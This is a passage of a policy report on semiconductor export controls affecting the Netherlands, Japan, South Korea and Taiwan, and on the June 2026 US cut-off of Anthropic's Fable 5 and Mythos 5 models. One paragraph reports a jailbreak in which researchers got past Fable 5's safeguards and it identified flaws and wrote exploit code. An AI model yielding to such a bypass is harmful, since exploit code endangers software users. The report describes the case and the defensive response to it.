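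Negotiators have since softened the part on servicing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of being banned outright. The March draft also mentioned licences but required officials to refuse them. If the new version drops that requirement, ASML might keep some of its servicing business, though American officials would decide how much.

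### The bill's status in Congress

The MATCH Act was not law as of 8 December 2026, and it was unclear whether Congress would pass it by the end of the year. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced it in April. Congressional leaders later agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it on 3 December, according to Faisal.

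A few days later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the proposal was too broad and might not make it into the defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that he wanted amendments first and thought the vote could slip into the next year. He still expected enough support for further limits on exports of chip technology to China. Scott's approval removed a procedural obstacle but did not settle the final wording.

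If the bill does not pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Republicans control both houses only until then, but the change of majority would not necessarily stop the bill from passing, because it has prominent Democratic supporters, including Senators Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren.

The White House has kept some distance from the MATCH Act. A senior European official said it had responded to EU complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The Dutch government can infer little from this response about how strictly the administration would enforce the bill.

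### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that China exploits two gaps in the current controls. Rules that target particular companies are easy to avoid, because a banned company can buy through a subsidiary or front company. Allied rules are looser than American ones, so Dutch and Japanese firms can sell or service tools when American firms cannot. A countrywide ban on the most important tools would close the first gap, and common rules would close the second.

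*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), a statement from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, quotes outside supporters of the bill. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation accuses foreign suppliers of benefiting from American restraint while filling the gap it leaves.

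If a Chinese company can move a machine between two of its factories, an exporter's promise about the original buyer does little to control how the machine is used. A countrywide ban is much easier to check than a promise about use, but it also blocks more harmless sales, such as the sale of the machine for car chips described above.

The sponsors present the bill as a way to stay ahead of China in AI and to slow its military modernisation. Like the Dutch and Japanese ministers in 2023, they do not claim it would make frontier models safer. A larger American lead might give American labs time for more careful testing, but the bill would not require them to use that time for it.

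### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government's main complaint is about who decides its export controls. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told reporters, "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy" (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026). He added that the country could not accept the Match Act taking effect. On a visit to Beijing, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, also objected to "unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect" (quoted in The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026).

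The Netherlands already blocks exports of EUV machines to China and requires licences for many DUV machines, so its objection to the MATCH Act is not an argument for unrestricted trade. It could agree with Washington about a particular factory and still object to an American law that settled the matter. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government also cited the economic risk, so sovereignty and concern for ASML both give it reason to oppose the law.

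Parliament supports the government. The lower house asked the US Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", as Nieuws.nl reported in *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). Some members want protection at the European level, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The EU has a law that can forbid European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but if the EU used it here, ASML would break European law by complying with Washington and could lose its American components by refusing.

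The Dutch government has mostly relied on persuasion. By late June 2026, cabinet members had travelled to Washington twice in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. Darroch writes that the government hoped this would show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that more restrictions were unnecessary. Congressional leaders went ahead with the bill anyway. Sjoerdsma planned to return to Washington on 9 and 10 December.

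The European Commission has taken the Dutch side. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation and not impose them on one another. The MATCH draft begins with consultation but would impose the American controls on any ally that refuses to agree.

### Japan's quieter position

Japan has as much reason as the Netherlands to worry about the bill. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill could affect. China accounted for about two fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025. The mandatory list includes tools for etching and depositing materials, so the bill would also affect Japanese strengths outside lithography.

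Even so, the public dispute with Washington has been mainly Dutch and European. No Japanese minister is known to have campaigned against the bill as openly as Sjoerdsma. Japan may still oppose the bill but prefer to negotiate in private, particularly because it relies on the United States for its defence. It could also tighten its own rules and keep control of licensing, as the Netherlands did with the two older ASML models in 2024.

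Japan's choice would affect the Netherlands. Under the bill, the United States would judge each supplier country separately, so it could let Tokyo keep control of Japanese exports while taking control of Dutch ones. The Hague would then find it harder to argue that the American demands were unworkable.

### Whether bans speed up Chinese substitutes

ASML calls the MATCH Act a bad idea and argues that a blockade would make China develop its own machines faster, according to 快科技. This is plausible because Chinese factories have little reason to risk production on unproven local machines when they can buy reliable ones from ASML. If they can't, they have to work with local toolmakers, which then earn money and learn from their mistakes in real production.

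ASML also has a large financial interest in this conclusion. China was already supporting its own toolmakers before the strictest controls, so continued sales would not end that effort. Judging a ban means weighing how much faster Chinese tools would improve against how much chip production China would lose in the meantime.

China has gone without ASML's EUV machines since the export licence expired in 2019. A Chinese team had reportedly built a prototype by 2025, but the prototype had not yet produced working chips. Withholding the machines probably encouraged the project, but it also denied Chinese factories the best equipment for years. Controls on DUV machines may turn out differently, because the technology is simpler and Chinese companies are closer to making their own machines.

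The bill covers only tools that China cannot yet make well in large numbers, which seems intended to address part of the objection. But these are also the tools for which a Chinese replacement would be most valuable. The five-year limit would make Congress reconsider whether the controls still worked, but by then Chinese toolmakers could have had five years with much less foreign competition.

### Estimates of lost revenue

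ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Its dependence on China was therefore already falling before any new law. The estimates of what the MATCH Act could cost differ considerably:

| Source of estimate | Possible loss | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan, an investment bank | 10% of ASML's expected revenue in 2028 | Chinese demand for its less advanced tools dries up under the act |
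| *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch newspaper | Up to $9 billion in sales | The act bars ASML from selling or servicing machines in China |

Darroch reports JP Morgan's estimate, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports the newspaper's. The $9 billion looks like a worst case. For a company with yearly sales of about $45 billion, it would be 20% of revenue, which would mean losing the entire Chinese business. JP Morgan's estimate is about half of China's current share, possibly because the bank expects that share to keep falling, some Chinese business to survive or ASML to sell more elsewhere.

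Neither figure is a good guide to the final bill, since the softer rule on servicing could preserve some revenue. ASML could also lose sales that the estimates may leave out, because Chinese customers who fear losing repairs and spare parts might avoid its machines even if the United States granted licences. China could retaliate too, as it did in 2025 during a dispute with the Netherlands over the chipmaker Nexperia.

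### Who decides where the machines go

For now, the Dutch and Japanese governments issue the export licences and can refuse any sale, even one that the United States would accept. They have much less power to approve a sale that the United States opposes, because it can withhold American parts, restrict American engineers or end the exemption from the foreign direct product rule. In practice, the United States sets the minimum level of restriction, and the Dutch and Japanese governments decide individual cases above it.

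The MATCH Act would leave the Dutch and Japanese governments fewer cases to decide. Under the March draft, a Dutch official who thought a Chinese car-chip factory posed no danger would have to refuse it an immersion lithography machine, or American officials would. The softer treatment of servicing suggests that objections can change the details of such a law, although it is unclear whether Dutch lobbying was responsible.

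## Export controls on South Korean memory and Taiwanese chip production

Under export controls, a toolmaker such as ASML can lose customers, while a chip producer can also lose suppliers or the use of a factory. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC depend on American tools, sell much of their output to American companies and own factories in China that need new equipment every year. This gives the United States several ways to put pressure on them.

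### American limits on high-bandwidth memory

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. The stated goal was to weaken China's ability to produce the advanced chips used in AI, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to memory made in South Korea.

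A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for export to China if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. A typical HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres, which gives about 7.4, more than three times the limit. American officials said that all HBM then in production exceeded the limit.

Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for processors instead, so a Chinese company could still receive South Korean HBM inside an American processor that the United States allowed it to buy. The controls most harm Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which need separate stacks to put beside their own processors. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use its own HBM.

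The South Korean firms lost Chinese customers, but American demand was strong enough to absorb the memory. Their equipment suppliers did less well. The December 2024 rules exempted Dutch and Japanese toolmakers but not South Korean or Taiwanese ones.

### South Korean factories in China

Samsung makes NAND flash, the storage memory that keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Both companies make their HBM in South Korea, so these Chinese factories do not supply the memory that AI processors need most. The factories still matter to the companies' profits, which gives American officials leverage over the world's two largest HBM producers.

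When the United States restricted equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories in 2022, it made an exception for foreign-owned ones. From October 2023 this exception was open-ended. Suppliers could ship approved kinds of American equipment to South Korean-owned plants in China without a licence for each delivery.

The Commerce Department announced on 29 August 2025 that it would withdraw these authorisations at the end of the year. It called them a "Biden-era loophole" and replaced them with annual licences that limit quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report. The department said it would let the factories keep running but did not intend to license upgrades or expansion.

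NAND makers regularly add layers of memory cells to each chip, which lowers the cost per gigabyte. If a plant is allowed only to replace worn-out machines, it gradually becomes too expensive to compete. An annual licence also makes it hard to plan an investment that takes several years to pay off.

Both companies are nevertheless raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026). In October 2026 Samsung confirmed that it was modernising in close contact with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Reuters: Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы* (2026). These reports are hard to reconcile with a policy against upgrades. American officials may be treating some improvements as maintenance, or the companies may be using tools that need no American licence.

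SK hynix has tried to bargain for more American tools to fill empty factory space in Dalian, China. It argues that the extra revenue would help its American subsidiary, Solidigm, build two NAND plants in New York State for about $45 billion. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, still opposed sending more American tools to upgrade or expand the Dalian plant. The department had not formally refused, and the two sides were also negotiating a separate licence to maintain the plant in 2027.

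Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is undermining itself by making it harder for South Korean companies to earn the money it wants them to invest in America. The Dalian talks support this argument. They also show that offering a large investment can bring little in return. SK hynix's offer got it a meeting with the commerce secretary, but more than two months of talks had not produced the licence.

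### The customer checks required of TSMC

A foundry may not know who will end up with the chips it makes. In 2024 TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made the chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and then stopped supplying Sophgo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof to foundries. Since January 2025, they must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is a restricted AI chip, and get a licence to ship it, unless they can show otherwise. They can overcome this presumption in three ways, two of which the United States narrowed on 19 November 2026.

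| Basis for overcoming the presumption | Main requirement | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | The designer has approved or authorised status | Still available |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed to designers in China and certain other countries |
| Packaging by an approved company | That company confirms the transistor count | Closed to the same designers |

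The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, but no South Korean company. Designers from Taiwan, South Korea and other trusted countries can be "authorised" instead if they give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry must complete a vetting form and report to the bureau every quarter. Warning signs include a customer that seems to be paying too much and a freight company listed as the final destination.

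The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, only those that have applied can keep their authorised status, and only for 180 days.

Transistor counts are useful because a foundry can check them without seeing everything in a customer's design. A front company could order chips with 28 billion transistors each and have another firm join two of them in one package. Each chip would be below the 30 billion limit, but the finished product would have 56 billion. The rule therefore counts the transistors in the whole package. From 2027, the limit rises to 35 billion for packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but stays at 30 billion for packages with it, according to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law-firm summary.

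The November changes affect chip designers that are based, or have parent companies, in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이형두, 2026) reports that officials wanted to stop Chinese buyers from using front companies in Southeast Asia to order AI chips from South Korean and Taiwanese foundries. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, are South Korean, and they may lose work from small designers in the affected countries.

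Another American rule would extend trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the government's blacklists. The United States has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). If the rule returns, foundries such as TSMC will have to trace their customers' ownership through several layers of companies, some of which do not publish their shareholders.

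### Taiwan's own export rules

Taiwan has its own export controls. On 10 June 2025 its economics ministry added 601 foreign entities, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of restricted buyers of strategic high-tech goods. Taiwanese companies now need a government permit to sell such goods to those entities.

The change made little difference to TSMC's sales, because American rules had already ended its business with Huawei. It mattered more to smaller Taiwanese firms that sold materials, equipment or factory-building services to Chinese chipmakers. It also gave Taipei its own legal grounds to stop a sale, whether or not an American rule covered the product.

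Taiwan also restricts which processes TSMC may use in its factories abroad. Under an "N-2" rule that officials described in late 2025, these must be at least two generations behind the company's newest process in Taiwan. Officials had previously spoken of one generation. A law passed in April 2025 lets the government refuse investments abroad that would harm national security. How strict the rule is depends on what officials count as a generation, because chipmakers often sell improved versions of one process under new names.

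The rule applies to factories in friendly countries too, including TSMC's in Arizona. Keeping the newest processes at home protects jobs and skills. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's dependence on their factories makes a Chinese attack less likely and American help more likely, an idea called the "silicon shield". The evidence for it is indirect. An invasion would do China enormous harm even if TSMC did not exist, and nobody can know what an American president would do.

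### Tariffs and investment deals

The United States wants more of this production within its borders. In March 2025, TSMC announced that it would raise its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. That September, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States domestically produce half the chips it needs. Taiwan's vice-premier said her government would not agree to a fifty-fifty split.

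Under a trade deal announced on 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, a company building an American chip factory could import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards, without paying chip tariffs. If TSMC were building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month, it could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month free of these tariffs until the plant was finished.

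South Korea agreed in 2025 to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding. The United States promised South Korea chip tariffs no worse than those it offered any country with a comparable volume of chip trade, which in practice meant Taiwan. South Korea's tariffs therefore depend partly on the terms Taiwan negotiates.

The deals reduce the risk of tariffs but could weaken both countries' position later. The more chips TSMC can make in Arizona, the less the United States would lose if production in Taiwan stopped. Building that capacity will take years, and under the N-2 rule Taiwan would still have the newest processes. The Arizona factories also rely on engineers and suppliers from Taiwan, so they aren't a complete substitute.

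### An AI processor ordered by a Chinese company

Suppose a Chinese internet company orders Nvidia's H200, an AI processor that TSMC makes using HBM from SK hynix. The order is hypothetical for now, because Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it was no longer shipping these processors to China, but the rules that would apply to it are still in place.

| Stage | Washington | Taipei or Seoul |
|---|---|---|
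| SK hynix sends HBM to Taiwan | No licence under the HBM controls, because the memory is not going to China | Seoul applies its ordinary export checks |
| TSMC makes and packages the processor | Nvidia is an approved designer | Taipei has no Chinese buyer to check at this stage |
| The processor goes to the United States | A 25% tariff | Taipei sees an export to an American company |
| An American laboratory tests a sample | The laboratory must confirm the stated performance | No role |
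| Nvidia exports the processor to China | Officials decide on a licence case by case | No role |

H200 chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China because of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026, US officials have reviewed H200 exports to China case by case, but only if the chips leave from the United States. They would normally refuse to let TSMC ship the same chips straight from Taiwan. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the policy came with higher tariffs on chips in the same performance range, so the US government collects money on chips that are only passing through.

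The policy sets limits on two measures of chip performance. The first is "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 21,000. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The second measure is memory bandwidth, which has a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 reaches about 4,800. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a score of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

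Nvidia must also certify that the sale would not delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from them. This could be hard to certify when TSMC's advanced lines are full. Nvidia may ship China at most half as many H200s as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

Politics can also affect the decision. Kessler, who resisted SK hynix's request for Dalian, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

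An American licence does not guarantee that the chip reaches its buyer, because Beijing restricts imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each buyer's American allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large companies had received about 10,000 each.

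The buyer could try to use the chips somewhere else, but American officials confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Renting computing power abroad has become harder too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The new requirement does not cover separate HBM stacks.

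TSMC would need an American licence for an advanced processor designed in China, because the designer could not get approved status and, since November, neither kind of packaging check would help it. SK hynix would need another licence to send HBM to China. In either case, the United States or China would make the important decisions. Like the Netherlands and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could block a sale but not approve one over American objections.

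### Chinese pressure and American protection

China has several ways to press the two countries not to go along with the United States. After the Dalian dispute became public, the state-run *Global Times* urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. A newspaper commentary costs the chipmakers nothing, but China also has leverage over them because it is a large market for their memory and hosts some of their factories.

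China is starting to use technology controls as well. A draft rule would require a licence to export wafer-bonding technology for NAND memory, which joins memory cells and control circuits made on separate wafers. Downing (2026) reports in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* that the rule could endanger deals for the two South Korean firms to use patents from China's YMTC. The draft also covers technology for DRAM, but not finished chips or storage drives.

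Rare earths, metals used in chipmaking equipment and many other products, are a broader threat. In October 2025 China announced licensing rules for foreign goods containing its rare earths. It would review applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced logic chips or memory with at least 256 layers, categories that cover much of what TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix make. China suspended the rules a month later in a truce with the United States.

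Taiwan also faces a military threat from China, which claims the island as its territory and regularly holds exercises around it. China uses trade measures too. In July 2025, a month after Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC, China barred exports of goods with military uses to eight Taiwanese companies and institutes, which it accused of supporting Taiwanese independence.

Taiwan relies on the United States for most of its imported weapons, and in December 2025 Washington approved arms sales worth about $11 billion. American law commits the United States to provide defensive arms but doesn't oblige it to fight for Taiwan. South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, which stations about 28,500 troops there. Both governments have reason to avoid a serious quarrel with Washington over chips, but Taiwan's protection depends more on the goodwill of the administration in office.

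### What the licences test

Before licensing AI chip exports, the United States reviews the product, the buyer and the buyer's customers. An exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely. Nobody has to show that a model trained on the chips has passed a test for dangerous abilities, or that its developer could stop it from misbehaving.

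One condition closer to AI safety applies when the buyer rents out computing power. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without American permission. Read literally, this could prevent a Chinese lab from openly releasing the weights of a model it trained on rented H200s. The purpose is to control who gets the technology, and the condition would restrict a carefully tested model in the same way as a dangerous one.

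Taiwan's list restricts sales to particular buyers, and its N-2 rule keeps new manufacturing processes in Taiwan. South Korea checks exports of strategic goods and separately protects "national core technologies", including methods for designing and making advanced DRAM. None of these rules makes a sale depend on how a lab tests or releases its models. However, individual licences are usually confidential, so officials could have added such a condition to one without outsiders knowing.

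Taiwan has used chip exports for a political purpose. In September 2025 it announced that dozens of chip products would need approval before export to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it moved out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the measure within days, after South Africa asked for talks. South Africa was a small customer and the dispute was about Taiwan's own status, whereas an export condition aimed at American labs would affect TSMC's largest customers and the country that supplies Taiwan's weapons.

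## Access to American frontier models and the June 2026 cut-off

American export controls have mostly restricted machines, chips and memory, but on 12 June 2026 the United States used them to bar foreigners from two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June. Samsung and SK hynix, which make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, also lost access. The episode is therefore a rare test of whether a strong position in chips protects a country's access to frontier models.

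### Who had been allowed to use Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only the most skilled human experts can match it at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offers it to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme it started in April 2026 with an earlier version of Mythos. Members use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them.

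South Korea spent weeks trying to join the programme. On 11 May its science ministry met Anthropic's head of global policy. The foreign ministry, the intelligence service, the financial regulator and the safety institute also attended. Digital Today reported that the outcome was uncertain because the White House opposed expanding the programme and South Korea had no memorandum with Anthropic.

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in at least 15 countries. According to Reuters, the ministry confirmed the next day that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public body, had secured access. Samsung, SK hynix and the mobile operator SK Telecom also joined. Herald Business reported that KISA and SK Telecom could use the model by 4 June.

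Japan's request went through finance ministers. After the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, visited Tokyo in May, a source said Japan's three largest banks would get Mythos in about two weeks (Reuters, *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026). The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, later confirmed that the Americans had promised the Japanese government and trusted financial institutions access, but she warned that two weeks "sometimes turns into four weeks" (transcript, Japan's Financial Services Agency, 2026). It is unclear whether the banks had working access by 12 June.

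### The order and its legal form

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing, including to South Korea |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreigners; Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
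| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The Commerce Department imposed the restrictions in a letter from its secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within the United States. Lutnick threatened financial and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

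The order covered foreigners inside the United States because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve either a Dutch engineer in California or a bank in Tokyo. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that such an order can also cover indirect use, for example when a company's internal software automatically sends a foreign employee's request to the model.

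### Two explanations for the cut-off

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). One explanation is a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

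Anthropic considered the danger small. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 denied them little they could not get from a Chinese model.

The other explanation involves South Korea. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* account that Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations with early access to Mythos, then added others without promptly telling officials. Officials found that the additions included a South Korean telecom company they suspected of links with China. *Wired* identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The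 White House had ordered Anthropic to revoke the company's access days before the wider ban.

The reports give no evidence for the alleged links. South Korea's three main telecom operators, including SK Telecom, had already denied any involvement when *Wired* published its report, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

Both explanations could be true. According to the *Post*, the telecom affair weakened officials' trust in Anthropic, and the Amazon report then led them to act. The difference matters to other governments because they can investigate their own companies' links with China but can't fix an American model's safeguards.

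### How the controls ended

The administration restored access to Americans first. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

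- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to give American officials expanded access before release, technical staff to help with testing, and computing power.

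Washington thus got a frontier model's safeguards changed in less than three weeks by withholding permission to supply the model. None of the four chip-producing countries has comparable power over an American lab.

### When users in the four countries regained access

Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, though customers using it through some cloud companies may have waited longer. It is less clear when foreign organisations regained access to Mythos 5. By 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to expand access to its international partners. An update the next day stated that access to both models was restored but did not mention foreign members of Glasswing.

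| Country | Access to Mythos before the cut-off | Return of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | KISA and SK Telecom had working access; Samsung and SK hynix had joined Glasswing | Expected in stages; no public date |
| Japan | American promise to the government and trusted banks | No public date |
| Taiwan | Unclear whether any organisation had access | No public date |
| Netherlands | Unclear whether any organisation had access | No public date |

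*美정부, 앤트로픽 첨단 AI '미토스5' 수출통제 해제* (한, 2026) reported that South Korea was expected to regain access to the models. It named KISA, Samsung, SK hynix and SK Telecom as members whose use of them had been limited by the export controls.

KISA, which helps protect South Korean networks, had had access to Mythos for only about ten days when the order came. It lost a tool for finding weaknesses, while criminals could still use whatever other models they had. South Korea's science ministry announced a safety agreement with Anthropic on 18 June, while the ban was still in force, but the agreement did not restore KISA's access.

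### Whether any government used its chips as leverage

No government is publicly known to have threatened to withhold chips, memory or machines during the cut-off, or to have offered more of them. South Korea's science ministry first said it was in contact with Anthropic to establish the facts (서, 2026, *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중*). A ministry official then said the government was discussing possible responses under the Office of National Security (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*).

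The suggestion to use chips came from Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, who pointed out that no advanced model can run without semiconductors. He wanted South Korea to use its strength in manufacturing to become a trusted partner with continued access to the best models, and even he did not propose withholding memory.

The way the controls ended doesn't suggest that chips played a part either. The published terms concern Anthropic's conduct. Fable 5 returned everywhere on the same day, including in countries that make no chips, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

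South Korea may have raised the subject privately, and 18 days is a short time to prepare a credible threat, so the episode doesn't prove that chip leverage would fail if a government used it. But the order made no exception for Samsung or SK hynix, which is evidence against the idea that Washington would spare its most important suppliers without being asked.

### Becoming a trusted partner

Lim's advice would suit governments that want access soon. He expects Washington to give the best models only to trusted countries and to require very strict cybersecurity from them. A government could meet part of this requirement by checking which companies receive access, what equipment they use and who can see the results. South Korea would have benefited from such a check before SK Telecom joined Glasswing, whether or not the suspicion was justified.

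American officials would still decide whom to trust, and they could change their minds, as they briefly did about Britain's safety institute in September.

A bank that buys from two American labs is still exposed to decisions by the American government. In June Katayama announced that OpenAI was giving Japanese financial institutions access to its latest model, which teiss reports was believed to be on a par with Mythos. Having a second supplier could help if Anthropic had a technical failure or withdrew from Japan. But OpenAI was also limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the American government's request.

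### Japan's doctrine of autonomy and indispensability

The Cabinet Office's second Basic Plan, published two weeks after the controls ended, calls for a broader response. It says Japan should have "strategic autonomy", meaning it should not depend too heavily on any one country or company and can keep important systems running if supplies stop. One way to do this is to manage several models together. The plan also calls for "strategic indispensability", so that other countries need Japan's chips, equipment, materials and industrial data.

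The plan combines the two aims as "open AI sovereignty", meaning that Japan would share the work with like-minded countries instead of making everything itself. It would concentrate its own development on AI for particular industries and on "physical AI", such as robots, where data from Japanese factories could be an advantage. This avoids the cost of competing directly with the largest American models.

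Autonomy would help in a cut-off if the government's backup models included some that Washington could not turn off. A hospital could then switch to a Japanese or downloaded model, though the answers would be worse. Indispensability helps less directly, by giving other countries a reason to avoid a quarrel with Japan, and officials still have to use that reason in negotiations. South Korea's memory chips were already close to indispensable in June, but Seoul still lost access to Mythos.

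### South Korea's national models

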